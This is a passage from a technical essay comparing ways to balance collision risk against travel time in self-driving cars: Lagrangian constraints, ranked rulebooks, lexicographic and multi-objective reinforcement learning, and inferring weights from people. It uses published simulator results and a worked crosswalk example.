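$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

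where *J*R is the expected return and *J*C the expected sum of the costs, usually with discounting. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what this changes. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the limit is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the first policy, while constrained optimisation has to choose the second.

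Most programs can't search directly among the policies that satisfy the limit, because they don't know in advance which ones do. The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with an adjustable penalty λ, called a multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

Training then repeats four steps:

1. The program drives with its current policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. It adjusts the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
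3. It compares the measured cost with the limit.
4. It raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below, but never to less than zero.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the last step as

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

where α sets the size of the adjustment and the hat marks a measured value. Suppose the limit is 1 collision per 100 drives, λ is 10 and α is 100. If the car has 5 collisions in 100 drives, λ rises by 4 to 14, and the next version of the policy will be more careful. If the rate then falls to half a collision per 100 drives, λ drops to 13.5.

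At any moment, the program maximises an ordinary weighted sum, but it finds the weight on collisions itself. The designer only has to choose an acceptable collision rate, which is easier to discuss with outsiders than a weight of 14.

The method reacts to violations, so the car breaks the limit while learning. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) also notes that the multiplier tends to swing back and forth in practice. By the time the multiplier is high enough to stop the collisions, the policy may be too cautious, and then the multiplier falls until the collisions return.

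### Driving experiments

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods at simulated junctions without traffic lights. SAC is ordinary reinforcement learning with a collision penalty of 50 and no safety limit. Recovery RL hands control to a backup policy when the estimated danger passes a threshold. RUDC-T is one of two versions of the paper's own method. "Violations" are drives that ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and "frozen" drives are those that ran out of time because the car hardly moved.

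| Method | Violations | Frozen | Successful | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1% | 3.5% | 75.4% | 8.5 m/s |
| Lagrangian | 12.4% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 m/s |
| Recovery RL | 15.0% | 42.0% | 43.0% | 6.5 m/s |
| RUDC-T | 4.5% | 3.2% | 92.3% | 7.3 m/s |

Compared with SAC, the Lagrangian method reduced violations (crashes and rule breaches) by almost 9 percentage points, but frozen drives, in which the car got stuck, rose by nearly 10, so the share of successful drives hardly changed. This is still an improvement for people the car might have hit, but not for its passengers or the drivers behind it.

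When Li and colleagues tested the cars on left turns in denser traffic than in training, violations rose to 23.1% with the Lagrangian method and 35.3% with SAC. The limit still helped, but a car trained to stay within a limit in one kind of traffic can exceed it in another.

RUDC-T reduced both violations and freezing. Its policy is optimized for the worst quarter of possible returns, and a separate filter changes any action that would bring the car too close to something. The filter becomes stricter when five learned estimates of the outcome differ and more lenient when they are similar. The car was still slower than SAC's, but it completed many more drives.

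Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar pattern in another simulator, MetaDrive. They counted a violation each time the car hit something or left its lane. An ordinary learning program, PPO, reached its destination on 71% of drives and averaged 15.25 violations per drive. Adding a Lagrangian limit reduced the average to 2.56 but lowered the success rate to 63%. They then added a second constraint, which uses a neural network to check whether the next five steps stay within safe states. The success rate rose to 91% and the average fell to 1.31 violations.

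Some of the apparent conflict between safety and progress in these experiments therefore came from poor learning. The weaker methods were not on the Pareto front, so a better method could improve both safety and progress.

The CARLA results from Zhang and colleagues show that a collision rate can be misleading when it is reported without speed. A constrained program called TIRL-PPO had a collision rate of 0.173, against 0.262 for ordinary PPO, but its average speed was 0.07, against 0.45, and a car that barely moves has few opportunities to hit anything. The collision rates also varied between the three training runs by more than the difference between the two programs, so even the improvement in safety is uncertain.

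*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works out separately which changes to the policy would improve efficiency and which would improve safety, then looks for a change that helps both. It has the most impressive-sounding result, driving 600 kilometres in 50 new simulated scenarios without a collision. But a car that crashed once every 200 kilometres on average would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a test, and that crash rate is far too high for a public road.

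### The crossing example, with a limit

Suppose the limit at the crossing is 3 collisions in 100 million passes. Only the slow speed, with a risk of 2 in 100 million, meets it. The car then loses 10 seconds on every pass and leaves part of the permitted risk unused.

The car can save time by mixing speeds. If it chooses the middle speed on half its passes, at a risk of 4 in 100 million, and the slow speed on the other half, its average risk is exactly 3 in 100 million and its average delay is 6.5 seconds. Solutions to constrained problems often involve this kind of randomisation. A real car could probably choose a speed in between, but the example has only three speeds.

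The shadow price is the value of the time saved by loosening the limit slightly, divided by the added collision risk. Moving from the slow speed to the middle speed saves 7 seconds, worth 3.9 cents, and adds a collision risk of 2 in 100 million, so the shadow price is about $1.94 million per collision.

This is the same figure at which the cheapest speed switched from middle to slow under the first view. At that price, the two speeds have equal total costs, so a mixture can be optimal. The equal costs also explain why the Lagrangian method swings between the two speeds. When the multiplier is a little below $1.94 million, the program chooses the middle speed and exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises. When the multiplier is a little above that figure, the program chooses the slow speed and stays under the limit, so the multiplier falls again. Over many rounds the car may average out near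 the right mixture, but if training stops while the multiplier is too low, the finished car uses the middle speed every time and exceeds the limit.

Other limits imply other prices:

| Limit per 100 million passes | Best policy | Average delay | Shadow price of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | always fast | 0 s | $0 |
| 7 | half fast, half middle | 1.5 s | $278,000 |
| 3 | half middle, half slow | 6.5 s | $1.94 million |
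| below 2 | none of the speeds is safe enough | – | – |

### Does a limit only hide the price?

Supporters of the first view can use this table to argue that choosing a limit implicitly sets a price. Someone who picks a limit of 3 instead of 7 multiplies the price of a collision by seven, perhaps without knowing it. Hazra and colleagues prove a related result in the other direction. Under certain conditions, a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit leads to a solution of the constrained problem if the penalty is at least as large as the multiplier at the optimum.

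Separate limits can also make the car both slower and less safe than it needs to be, much as tuning each street separately did under the first view. Suppose the car meets the limit of 3 in 100 million on a second street with no delay, and a 2-second delay there would reduce the risk to 1 in 100 million. With a separate limit on each street, the car loses 6.5 seconds in total and has a combined risk of 6 in 100 million. If it took the first crossing at the middle speed and slowed down on the second street, it would lose 5 seconds and have a combined risk of 5 in 100 million. It can't do this because it would exceed the limit on the first street.

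A designer can avoid the waste by setting one limit for a whole trip or fleet, so that the same shadow price applies everywhere. The people at the first crossing would then face a risk of 4 in 100 million so that the total could be lower. Someone who thinks no one should have to bear more than a certain risk may prefer separate limits despite the extra delay.

A designer can easily answer the charge of hiding a price by calculating the shadow price and publishing it. Even then, a limit, unlike a fixed price, protects pedestrians from changes in what passengers will pay to save time. Under the first view, a car with a collision price of $1 million switches to the fast speed if the passenger's time is worth more than $72 an hour. Under a limit of 3 in 100 million, the car keeps the same mixture of speeds for every passenger. The shadow price rises to about $7 million for a passenger whose time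 is worth $72 an hour, but the person behind the van is in no more danger than before.

### Rare bad cases within a safe average

A car can meet a limit on expected harm and still be very dangerous in a few places. If its risk is 2 in 100 million at 99% of crossings and 102 in 100 million at the rest, its average risk is 3 in 100 million. The car would meet a limit set at that average, even though people at the dangerous crossings face 51 times as much risk as everyone else. Hu and colleagues raise this problem about constrained learning in general, since a limit on expected harm over a whole drive can still allow unsafe individual states.

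Their answer is the additional check on the next five steps. Li and colleagues instead replace the average return with conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, in their case the worst quarter. This helps with fairly common outcomes but does less for extremely rare ones, such as collisions. Even in the worst quarter of passes through a crosswalk, nearly all are collision-free. Collisions are four times as frequent in that quarter as in all passes, so averaging over it has the same effect as multiplying the collision penalty by four. At the crossing, this would raise the price of a collision from $1 million to $4 million and change the chosen speed from the middle one to the slow one. That may be sensible, but it raises the price without providing a guarantee.

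A constraint that applies at every moment, like the RSS distance, requires assumptions about what other people might do at each moment, rather than an average over places.

### Guarantees and other drivers

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that cars following the RSS rule for distances along the road don't collide. The proof assumes that cars move as the model describes, so it doesn't apply if the brakes are weaker than assumed or the sensors miss the car in front. The paper also uses simulator tests to look for cases where the cars' behaviour departs from the model, which is a sensible way to check how far the proof can be trusted.

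In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) describe a system that predicts where nearby vehicles will go and blocks any action that could lead to a collision. A learned policy chooses among the remaining actions. There were no collisions in training, which took 20,000 simulated trials for each policy. But they acknowledge that their safety guarantee assumes other drivers behave roughly as they have in the past and aren't trying to cause a crash.

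In one of their worked examples, the safety margin is 15 metres and random prediction errors have a standard deviation of 3 metres. They assume that the other driver also moves up to 8 metres out of the way. A prediction error would then have to exceed 23 metres to use up the margin, and their formula puts the probability of this at less than 0.9%. Without the other driver's help, the same formula gives 2%. These are upper bounds that hold for almost any distribution of errors, so the true probabilities may be much lower, but the bounds are far too weak to show that they are as low as one in a billion.

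Defenders of fixed constraints can reply that every method relies on assumptions about other drivers, including the first view's estimates of collision probability. These assumptions are harder to find inside a neural network than in a formula with four or five parameters. With the formula, an investigator can check after a crash whether the car in front braked harder than *b*max. This advantage helps more with assigning blame than with preventing the crash.

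### When no action satisfies the limit

If the limit at the crossing were 1 in 100 million, none of the three speeds would meet it, and the car would have to stop or take another road. Isele and colleagues' car waits at the junction whenever its predictions rule out every way of crossing. Their 20-second time limit starts only when a safe action first becomes available, so their count of timeouts leaves out any earlier waiting, which could be most of the wait in heavy traffic.

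Caution can also cause collisions. In Hu and colleagues' roundabout tests, their method had a higher average cost per drive than a competing method (0.88 against 0.60) because other vehicles ran into the car while it waited to give way. The competing method wasn't better overall, since it completed only 72% of its drives, compared with 94% for theirs.

One remedy is to penalise waiting. Isele and colleagues tried penalties of 1, 5 and 10 for running out of time, and the size of the penalty affected how often the car timed out. Another is to relax the constraints when the program is confident, as RUDC-T does. Both seem to work reasonably well in simulators, but they bring back a choice that the limit was supposed to remove. The designer has to decide how much a timeout matters, or how much of the safety margin the car may give up when its estimates agree.

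Limits can also conflict with each other. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) considers a car that must stay under a maximum rate of acceleration, which also restricts braking, and keep a minimum distance from pedestrians. If the car detects a pedestrian late, it can't do both. In a simple simulation, a car that learned from an expert driver with only the acceleration limit imposed hit pedestrians more often than the expert, because it couldn't brake hard enough. Most people would let the car break the acceleration limit in that situation. To build this preference into the car, the designer has to rank the limits, which is one of the methods in the third view.

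## Third view: keep the objectives separate

A designer may be sure that hitting a pedestrian is worse than braking too sharply but unable to say how many times worse. Supporters of the third view think this is normal. A weighted sum forces the designer to make up a number, which the car then applies in situations nobody thought about. Supporters therefore keep a separate score for each objective. Some rank the objectives and consider a lower one only when the higher ones don't determine the choice. Others compute many policies that balance risk and delay differently, and let someone choose among them after seeing the results.

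### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy specified what its cars should do. It defines a rule as a function that scores how badly an outcome breaks a requirement, with zero for full compliance, and a rulebook as a ranked set of rules.

The scores matter most when a car has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule gives 1 for any speeding, slowing down a little doesn't improve the score of a car that is already over the limit. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time above the limit instead, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest basing the score on the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook forbids nothing outright, so the car still picks the least bad option when all of them are terrible.

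Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less badly:

$$x\precsim y\iff \text{for all } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{there is } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

In one of their examples, an obstacle stands in the lane and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
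|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Suppose the rule against getting blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest, but nobody has decided whether staying in the lane outranks keeping clear of the obstacle. Path a then ranks below all the others, and c ranks above d because it is shorter. Paths b and c can't be compared. Engineers who don't mind which of the two the car takes can leave those two rules unranked. If they do mind, they can rank clearance first, so that the car takes c, or lane keeping first, so that it takes b.

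Another of their tests shows how much one such decision can change a car's behaviour. The planner of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second received false detections of two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above the rest, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The second ranking avoids blame but makes the impact faster, which may serve a company's legal interests better than the safety of the people in the two vehicles.

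Rules can also share a rank, and designers may then merge them into one weighted sum. Censi and colleagues do this for sharp turning and for changing lanes too near a junction, and the car's path changes with the weight they choose. So a rulebook can still contain weighted sums, but only among objectives the designer considers equally important.

### Strict ranking at the crossing

If collision risk ranks above time at the crossing, the car always takes the slow speed, whether the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour or $2,000, because 2 in 100 million is the lowest risk of the three. The car would even choose a fourth speed that took an hour if it lowered the risk from 2 to 1.999 in 100 million. If the car may also stay where it is, it does so, since a car that never crosses can't hit anybody on the crosswalk. Time would count only between options with exactly equal risks, which are rare.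 Abouelazm and colleagues give this as a reason against applying a strict order to learned estimates, since a negligible gain in clearance can outweigh a lot of progress and the car may end up standing still.

One older method, from *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013), rules out standing still by putting arrival first. It looks for the path that breaks the safety rules least among those certain to reach the goal. At the crossing, this gives the slow speed again. The paper's examples of safety rules are "always travel in right lane" and not changing lanes too often, and putting arrival ahead of rules like those is sensible. But if the rule concerned collisions, the car would have to cross no matter how dangerous the slow speed was.

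Most designers would rather ignore small differences in risk. Suppose that risks within 3 in 100 million of each other count as equal. The middle and slow speeds differ by only 2 in 100 million, so they tie on risk, and the middle speed is preferred because it takes less time. The fast speed is excluded because its risk is 6 in 100 million higher than the middle speed's.

### Rulebooks with a risk threshold

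The original rulebooks judge outcomes after the fact, when everybody knows whether the pedestrian stepped out. A car has to choose before then. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends them by giving each rule a measure of risk ρ, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold γ. The score of a planned path τ becomes

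$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau)=\max\{\rho(\tau)-\gamma,\;0\}$$

so every path whose risk stays below the threshold scores zero, and lower-ranked rules decide among them.

In her worked example, which uses invented probabilities, a car travelling at 15 metres per second is about to pass people on a sidewalk 25 metres ahead. The score for hitting someone is the square of the impact speed.

| Option | Chance of a collision | Score if it happens | Average score | Other rules broken |
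|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | slows traffic a little |
| Brake hard and stop | none | – | 0 | stops traffic, jolts passengers |
| Move over by 1 metre | none | – | 0 | leaves the lane |

Gentle braking makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians who mean to cross take it as a sign that they can go. So a slower car isn't always safer, and the crossing example leaves this out.

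The ranking puts pedestrians first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort without an order between them. With no threshold, the hard stop wins, and the car would make an emergency stop whenever it passed people on a sidewalk. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going. If the designer rejects that risk but tolerates a metre outside the lane, the car moves over. Gentle braking wins if the designer looks only at the worst case and accepts an impact score of up to 200, which driving on exceeds, even though gentle braking is the most likely of the four options to hit somebody. The measure of risk can therefore matter as much as the ranking.

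A threshold on the top rule works much like the limit in the second view, except when no option meets it. If the threshold at the crossing is 1 in 100 million, all three speeds are over it, and the car takes the slow one because its excess is the smallest. The car can still proceed, provided that staying put isn't one of the options.

### Learning with ranked objectives

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how a program can learn under a strict ranking, which they call a lexicographic order. The simplest version keeps a separate estimate *Q* of the expected return for each objective. In each situation it starts with all the actions and filters them, one objective at a time:

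$$\Delta_{i+1}=\Big\{a\in\Delta_i:\ Q_i(a)\ \ge\ \max_{a'\in\Delta_i}Q_i(a')-\tau\Big\}$$

Here Δ is the set of surviving actions and τ is now a tolerance. The program keeps every action within τ of the best survivor on safety, does the same for the next objective, and then picks at random from the remaining actions. Some tolerance is necessary because learned estimates are noisy and exact ties are rare.

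The tolerance applies to every decision, so losses that are negligible for one press of the brake pedal may add up to a significant loss over a trip. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the loss on the top objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, that bound is 100 times the tolerance.

The main advantage of ranking the objectives over setting a safety limit is that the designer doesn't have to know in advance how safe a car can be, because a ranked learner should come close to the lowest achievable risk anyway.

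The experiments had mixed results. In a grid world with unsafe squares and random pushes, the safest program, which used the filter described above, earned no reward. Two other ranked programs were about as safe as two of the competing constrained methods and earned more reward than either. In a simulated junction with dense traffic, where the car received a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision, every program collided about as often as a car acting at random, though several still got better at arriving. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the program falls back on the objective it can improve. This seems the wrong way for a car to fail, because a program that hasn't learned to avoid collisions should probably not be improving its arrival rate.

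Software that ranks the objectives can still use weighted sums, with the designer supplying the order and the program finding the numbers. The two better programs in the grid world adjust their policies using a weighted sum of the objectives, and they change the weights as they learn, much as the Lagrangian method does. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) describes a planner that combines five ranked rules, including one about arriving at a set time, into a single function with a parameter that grows during the calculation.

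### One estimate per objective

Abouelazm and colleagues apply ranking to cars that learn from camera and laser-scanner data. Their order is safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), then risk (keeping a distance from others), lane keeping, progress and comfort. One neural network processes the sensor data, and a separate output for each objective estimates the whole range of possible returns, from the worst outcomes to the best. To compare actions on one objective, the program:

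1. puts all the estimates on a common scale
2. builds an ideal range by taking, at each point from worst to best, the highest value that any action achieves
3. scores each action by its average distance from this ideal
4. treats two actions as equal if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance

The program removes actions that are clearly worse on a higher-priority objective before it compares the rest on a lower-priority one, and it applies the same filter to its training targets.

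They present the comparison as one that uses the full distribution of returns. On the published formula it uses less than that. The ideal is never worse than any action at any point, so all the distances run in the same direction, and for *n* points

$$\text{score}(a)=-\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(z^*_k-z_k(a)\big)=\bar z(a)-\bar z^*$$

where *z* is an action's rescaled return, *z*\* is the ideal, and a bar marks an average. When the program subtracts one score from another, the ideal cancels and only the difference between the two average returns remains. A rare crash then counts for no more than it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. Whatever improvement the method brings presumably comes from the ranking and the tolerance.

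The improvement is considerable. The tests took place in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights that the cars had not seen in training. The table gives the share of drives that ended in a collision, with the share that succeeded in brackets:

| Method | Traffic at 50% of maximum | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8% (73.7%) | 47.2% (51.3%) | 53.8% (43.4%) |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 27.2% (70.4%) | 45.1% (53.2%) | 48.5% (49.8%) |
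| Separate estimates, averaged | 40.3% (59.4%) | 61.7% (37.4%) | 60.4% (39.1%) |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7% (76.3%) | 40.3% (58.0%) | 51.2% (45.5%) |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5% (81.6%) | 31.4% (67.9%) | 35.3% (63.7%) |

Keeping separate estimates does not help by itself. The program that kept them separate but averaged them to choose an action did worst of the five. The ranked car's performance also depended heavily on the size of the tolerance. In the densest traffic, it did much better than the larger weighted-sum network with a tolerance of 0.2, but no better with 0.4. Abouelazm and colleagues also tried comparing actions by their worst outcomes alone, and those cars crashed on 45% to 74% of drives.

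The baselines used one set of weights, so the results don't show that ranking would beat every weighted sum. The weighted-sum programs also varied a lot between runs. Even in the lightest traffic, the best car that used ranking crashed on more than one drive in six, so the results are evidence about how to train research software but little evidence about whether ranking would make a road-ready car safer.

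### When tolerances go round in a circle

A tolerance can make preferences inconsistent. Suppose the car at the crossing compares two speeds at a time and treats risks within 7 in 100 million as equal:

- Fast against middle: the risks differ by 6, so they tie, and fast wins on time.
- Middle against slow: the risks differ by 2, so they tie, and middle wins on time.
- Fast against slow: the risks differ by 8, so slow wins on risk.

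The fast plan beats the middle one, the middle one beats the slow one, and the slow one beats the fast one. A planner that kept comparing its current plan with one alternative, and switching whenever the alternative won, would never settle on a plan.

Strict rulebooks can't produce such a circle, because every difference counts, however small. Censi and colleagues prove that their ranking of outcomes is consistent. Wongpiromsarn applies the threshold to each path separately, not to pairs of paths, so the proof still holds. With a threshold of 7 in 100 million, the slow and middle speeds both score zero on risk and the fast speed scores 3, so the car picks the middle speed.

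Skalse and colleagues measure the tolerance from the best surviving action. The lowest risk is 2, so actions with a risk of up to 9 survive. This eliminates the fast speed, and the middle speed is chosen because it takes less time than the slow one. Abouelazm and colleagues compare pairs of actions, but an eliminated action can't eliminate another one later. The slow speed eliminates the fast speed on risk, so the fast speed can't then eliminate the middle speed on time. Their method also guarantees that at least one action always survives. All three methods therefore avoid the circle and choose the middle speed.

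In the two learning methods, though, the choice can depend on options that the car doesn't take. Suppose a van is following so closely that the slow speed is unavailable. The lowest remaining risk is 4, so every option with a risk of up to 11 survives. The car now picks the fast speed, the most dangerous option, although nothing about the middle speed has changed. Adding a safer option can also make the car choose a slower speed. With a tolerance of 3, the car picks the middle speed from the three on offer, but if staying put counts as an option with no risk, only options with a risk of up to 3 survive and it picks the slow speed.

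A fixed threshold doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the designer has to know a suitable threshold beforehand, and ranked learning was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

### Computing many compromises first

The other way to keep the objectives separate is multi-objective reinforcement learning. The reward at each step is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and so is the expected return of a policy. In general no policy is best on every objective, so the program searches for a set of policies that approximates the Pareto front.

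The simplest way to get such a set is to train many times with different weights and plot the results. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* for a left turn across a simulated junction with another car and a pedestrian. The reward was 1 for completing the turn, with a penalty of 1 to 5 for a collision and 0 to 0.05 for each step. They measured collisions and crossing time for each combination.

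With a collision penalty of 5, the car stayed parked at its starting position, even though the reward function didn't favour staying there. A car that completed 99% of its turns and crashed on 1% would score 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94 before discounting and step costs, while a parked car would score nothing for arriving. The learning algorithm evidently failed to find the better policy. A front measured this way therefore shows only the policies that training found, which may be much worse than the best possible ones.

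Bouton and colleagues compared these policies with a two-stage method. Before training, their program calculated each action's highest probability of finishing the turn without a collision and removed actions that didn't reach 99.99%. The learner then looked for the quickest way through using the remaining actions. In 10,000 simulated turns, the two-stage car had no collisions and took 28.5 steps on average, while the ordinary learner collided on 0.96% of turns and took 22.2 steps. No collisions in 10,000 turns is compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 10,000. With only a pedestrian to avoid, the two-stage car was both safer and faster. It also reached combinations of safety and speed that no setting of the reward weights had produced.

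### Compromises that no weights select

Such gaps may come from poor training, but they can also have a mathematical cause that perfect training wouldn't remove. If the middle speed in the crossing example instead added 6 seconds and had a risk of 7 in 100 million, it would still be on the Pareto front, because the fast speed is riskier and the slow speed takes longer.

With time at $20 an hour, the middle speed now costs 3.3 cents more in delay than the fast speed and lowers the collision risk by 3 in 100 million, so it beats the fast speed only if a collision costs more than about $1.11 million. The slow speed costs another 2.2 cents and lowers the risk by a further 5 in 100 million, so the middle speed beats it only if a collision costs less than about $444,000. Both conditions can't hold at once, so the middle speed is never the best choice. As the cost assigned to a collision rises,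 the best choice changes directly from fast to slow at about $694,000.

On a graph of delay against risk, the middle speed now lies on the higher-delay, higher-risk side of the straight line between the other two. Whatever weights the designer chooses, one of the other two speeds will therefore have a lower weighted sum. Other rules can select the middle speed. For example, a designer could measure how far each speed falls short of the lowest delay and the lowest risk available, count one second as equal to 1 in 100 million, and choose the speed whose larger shortfall is smallest. The larger shortfall is 8 for the fast speed, 6 for the middle and 10 for the slow, so the designer would choose the middle speed.

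It isn't obvious that anybody should want it. A car that takes the fast speed on 62.5% of its passes and the slow speed on 37.5% has an average risk of

$$0.625\times 10+0.375\times 2=7$$

in 100 million, the same as the middle speed, with an average delay of 3.75 seconds instead of 6. Defenders of weighted sums can say that the compromises they miss are ones that a mixture beats. That is correct if the car may mix.

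### Would a random mix be acceptable?

The argument for mixing is that, over millions of passes, it causes as many collisions as always driving at the middle speed and saves passengers an average of 2.25 seconds per pass. Nobody knows in advance which passes will be fast, so someone who uses the crosswalk every day faces the same average risk either way.

But a person hit on a fast pass faced five times the risk of a slow pass only because of a random number. An investigator would find no other reason in the log, and "it averages out" is a poor answer to give the family. Someone who thinks that no single pass should carry a risk above 8 in 100 million would also reject the mixture, since most of its passes do. Randomness also makes a car harder to predict. In Wongpiromsarn's example, pedestrians react to what the car does, and people can't learn what to expect if identical cars pass the same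 van at very different speeds.

A fixed pattern seems better than a random one. If the car drives slowly at times of day when people are about and fast when the street is usually empty, it can keep the same proportions of slow and fast passes and cause fewer collisions than a random mixture would. An investigator could also find a reason for the car's speed on a given pass. Where the car can't tell safer passes from more dangerous ones, the middle speed may be worth the extra 2.25 seconds because it is easier to explain, even though it does worse on average.

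### Policies that take the weights as input

Training a separate policy for every compromise takes a lot of computation. A single policy can instead take the weights as an input, along with the sensor readings. During training, the program draws a new set of weights for each drive, feeds them to the policy and scores the drive with them. Somebody can then change the balance in the finished policy by changing the weights, without retraining it. At the original crossing, one network would drive fast for a collision price of $200,000, at the middle speed for $1 million and slowly for $3 million. Abouelazm and colleagues cite two driving programs that adjust qualities such as comfort or aggressiveness while the car is in use, but object that these emphasise parts of a total reward without respecting any order of priority. If the weights form a weighted sum, the policy also can't learn compromises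 that no weighted sum favours. With the altered numbers, no input would produce the middle speed.

*EvaDrive* (Jiao, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a project with participants from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses fronts of paths instead of policies. Its program proposes 64 paths for the next few seconds and scores each on several objectives. It then keeps the paths on the Pareto front and uses a sample of them to guide another round of proposals. The front held 8.5 paths on average after two rounds but only 3.2 after four, so further refinement left fewer paths to choose from.

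The paper calls the approach free of scalarization (the reduction of several objectives to one number), but its training objective is a weighted sum. Jiao and colleagues first let the program learn the weights. It moved them towards whatever was easiest to improve, and the results got worse on every measure, collisions included. So they set the weights by hand, in several driving styles. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, two of the styles compare as follows, with 100 as the best possible score:

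| Style | Avoiding collisions | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 99.1 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Aggressive | 98.7 | 93.3 | 94.9 |

The aggressive style makes 7% more progress, but its shortfall from a perfect collision score is 1.3 points instead of 0.9, which is almost 50% larger. The benchmark's overall score favours the aggressive style. A team that picks its style by that score adopts the benchmark's trade-off between safety and speed instead of choosing its own.

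### Somebody still has to choose

The main objection to the third view is that it postpones the decision without removing it. When the tolerance at the original crossing is measured from the best option, a tolerance below 2 in 100 million gives the slow speed, one from 2 up to 8 in 100 million gives the middle speed, and anything higher, including 8 itself, gives the fast speed. Raising the tolerance takes the car through the same three speeds as lowering the price of a collision. Somebody who looks at the front and picks the middle speed has acted as if a collision cost between $278,000 and $1.94 million, even if they would never write down such a figure.

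The choice can also go largely unnoticed. Abouelazm and colleagues used success rate to choose the version of their car they call their best. Another version, which applied the ranking while driving but not in training, had slightly fewer collisions and road departures combined at all three traffic levels (34.8% against 36.0% in the densest traffic), but completed fewer drives in heavier traffic. Their own order puts safety first, so a strict reading of it would favour this other version, although the differences in safety are small enough to be chance.

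Showing people the front gets harder as objectives are added. If 64 options have random, unrelated scores, about 5 are on the front with two objectives and about 12 with three. Knox and colleagues list eight things that a drive affects. With eight objectives, the front could include most of the options, and a person choosing among them would probably use a rule of thumb that amounts to a set of weights.

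Supporters can reply that it matters who makes the choice and when. Someone who picks from a front has seen the trade-offs that someone setting weights before training has to guess. A ranking also makes a decision easier to explain afterwards. Wongpiromsarn proves that if another path does better than the chosen one on some rule, the chosen path must do better on a rule that doesn't rank lower. An engineer can then show a regulator which rule that was.

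Censi and colleagues accept the objection. Their cars ran on about 15 rules in a limited area, and they estimate that covering all of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rules as minor as not scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety first and consider the order of the other groups open to discussion. They therefore think national or global regulation should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate, and manufacturers can decide the rest. Wongpiromsarn cites a study of preference data in which people disagreed about the best way to drive, so the debate may not produce one answer.

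## Fourth view: take the trade-off from the people affected

Somebody has to choose the price, the limit or the tolerance, and in most of the designs described so far an engineer did. Supporters of the fourth view think this is the wrong person. An engineer can know how to train a neural network without knowing how much a stranger minds waiting ten seconds, or how much risk the residents of a street will put up with. The engineer may also work for a company that earns more when its cars make more trips a day, while the people on the crosswalk have no say in what that company does.

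There are two alternatives to having engineers choose the weights. A program can infer them from how people drive, or from which of two drives people prefer. Public bodies can also set the weights, or a standard that any weights must meet. Inference assumes that people already have a trade-off that only needs measuring. Supporters of a public decision doubt this, or think that people's preferences don't determine what a car should be allowed to do to others.

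### Weights from driving records

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded driving and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best driving under a given reward function. The designer lists features of a drive, such as how long it takes and how much room it leaves around other people. The program then adjusts the weights on these features until the recorded drives score higher than other drives the same people could have made. A program that only imitates drivers, as the merging policy of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did at first, learns which actions people take. Weights are more useful than imitated actions because a designer can apply them on streets where nobody has recorded driving.

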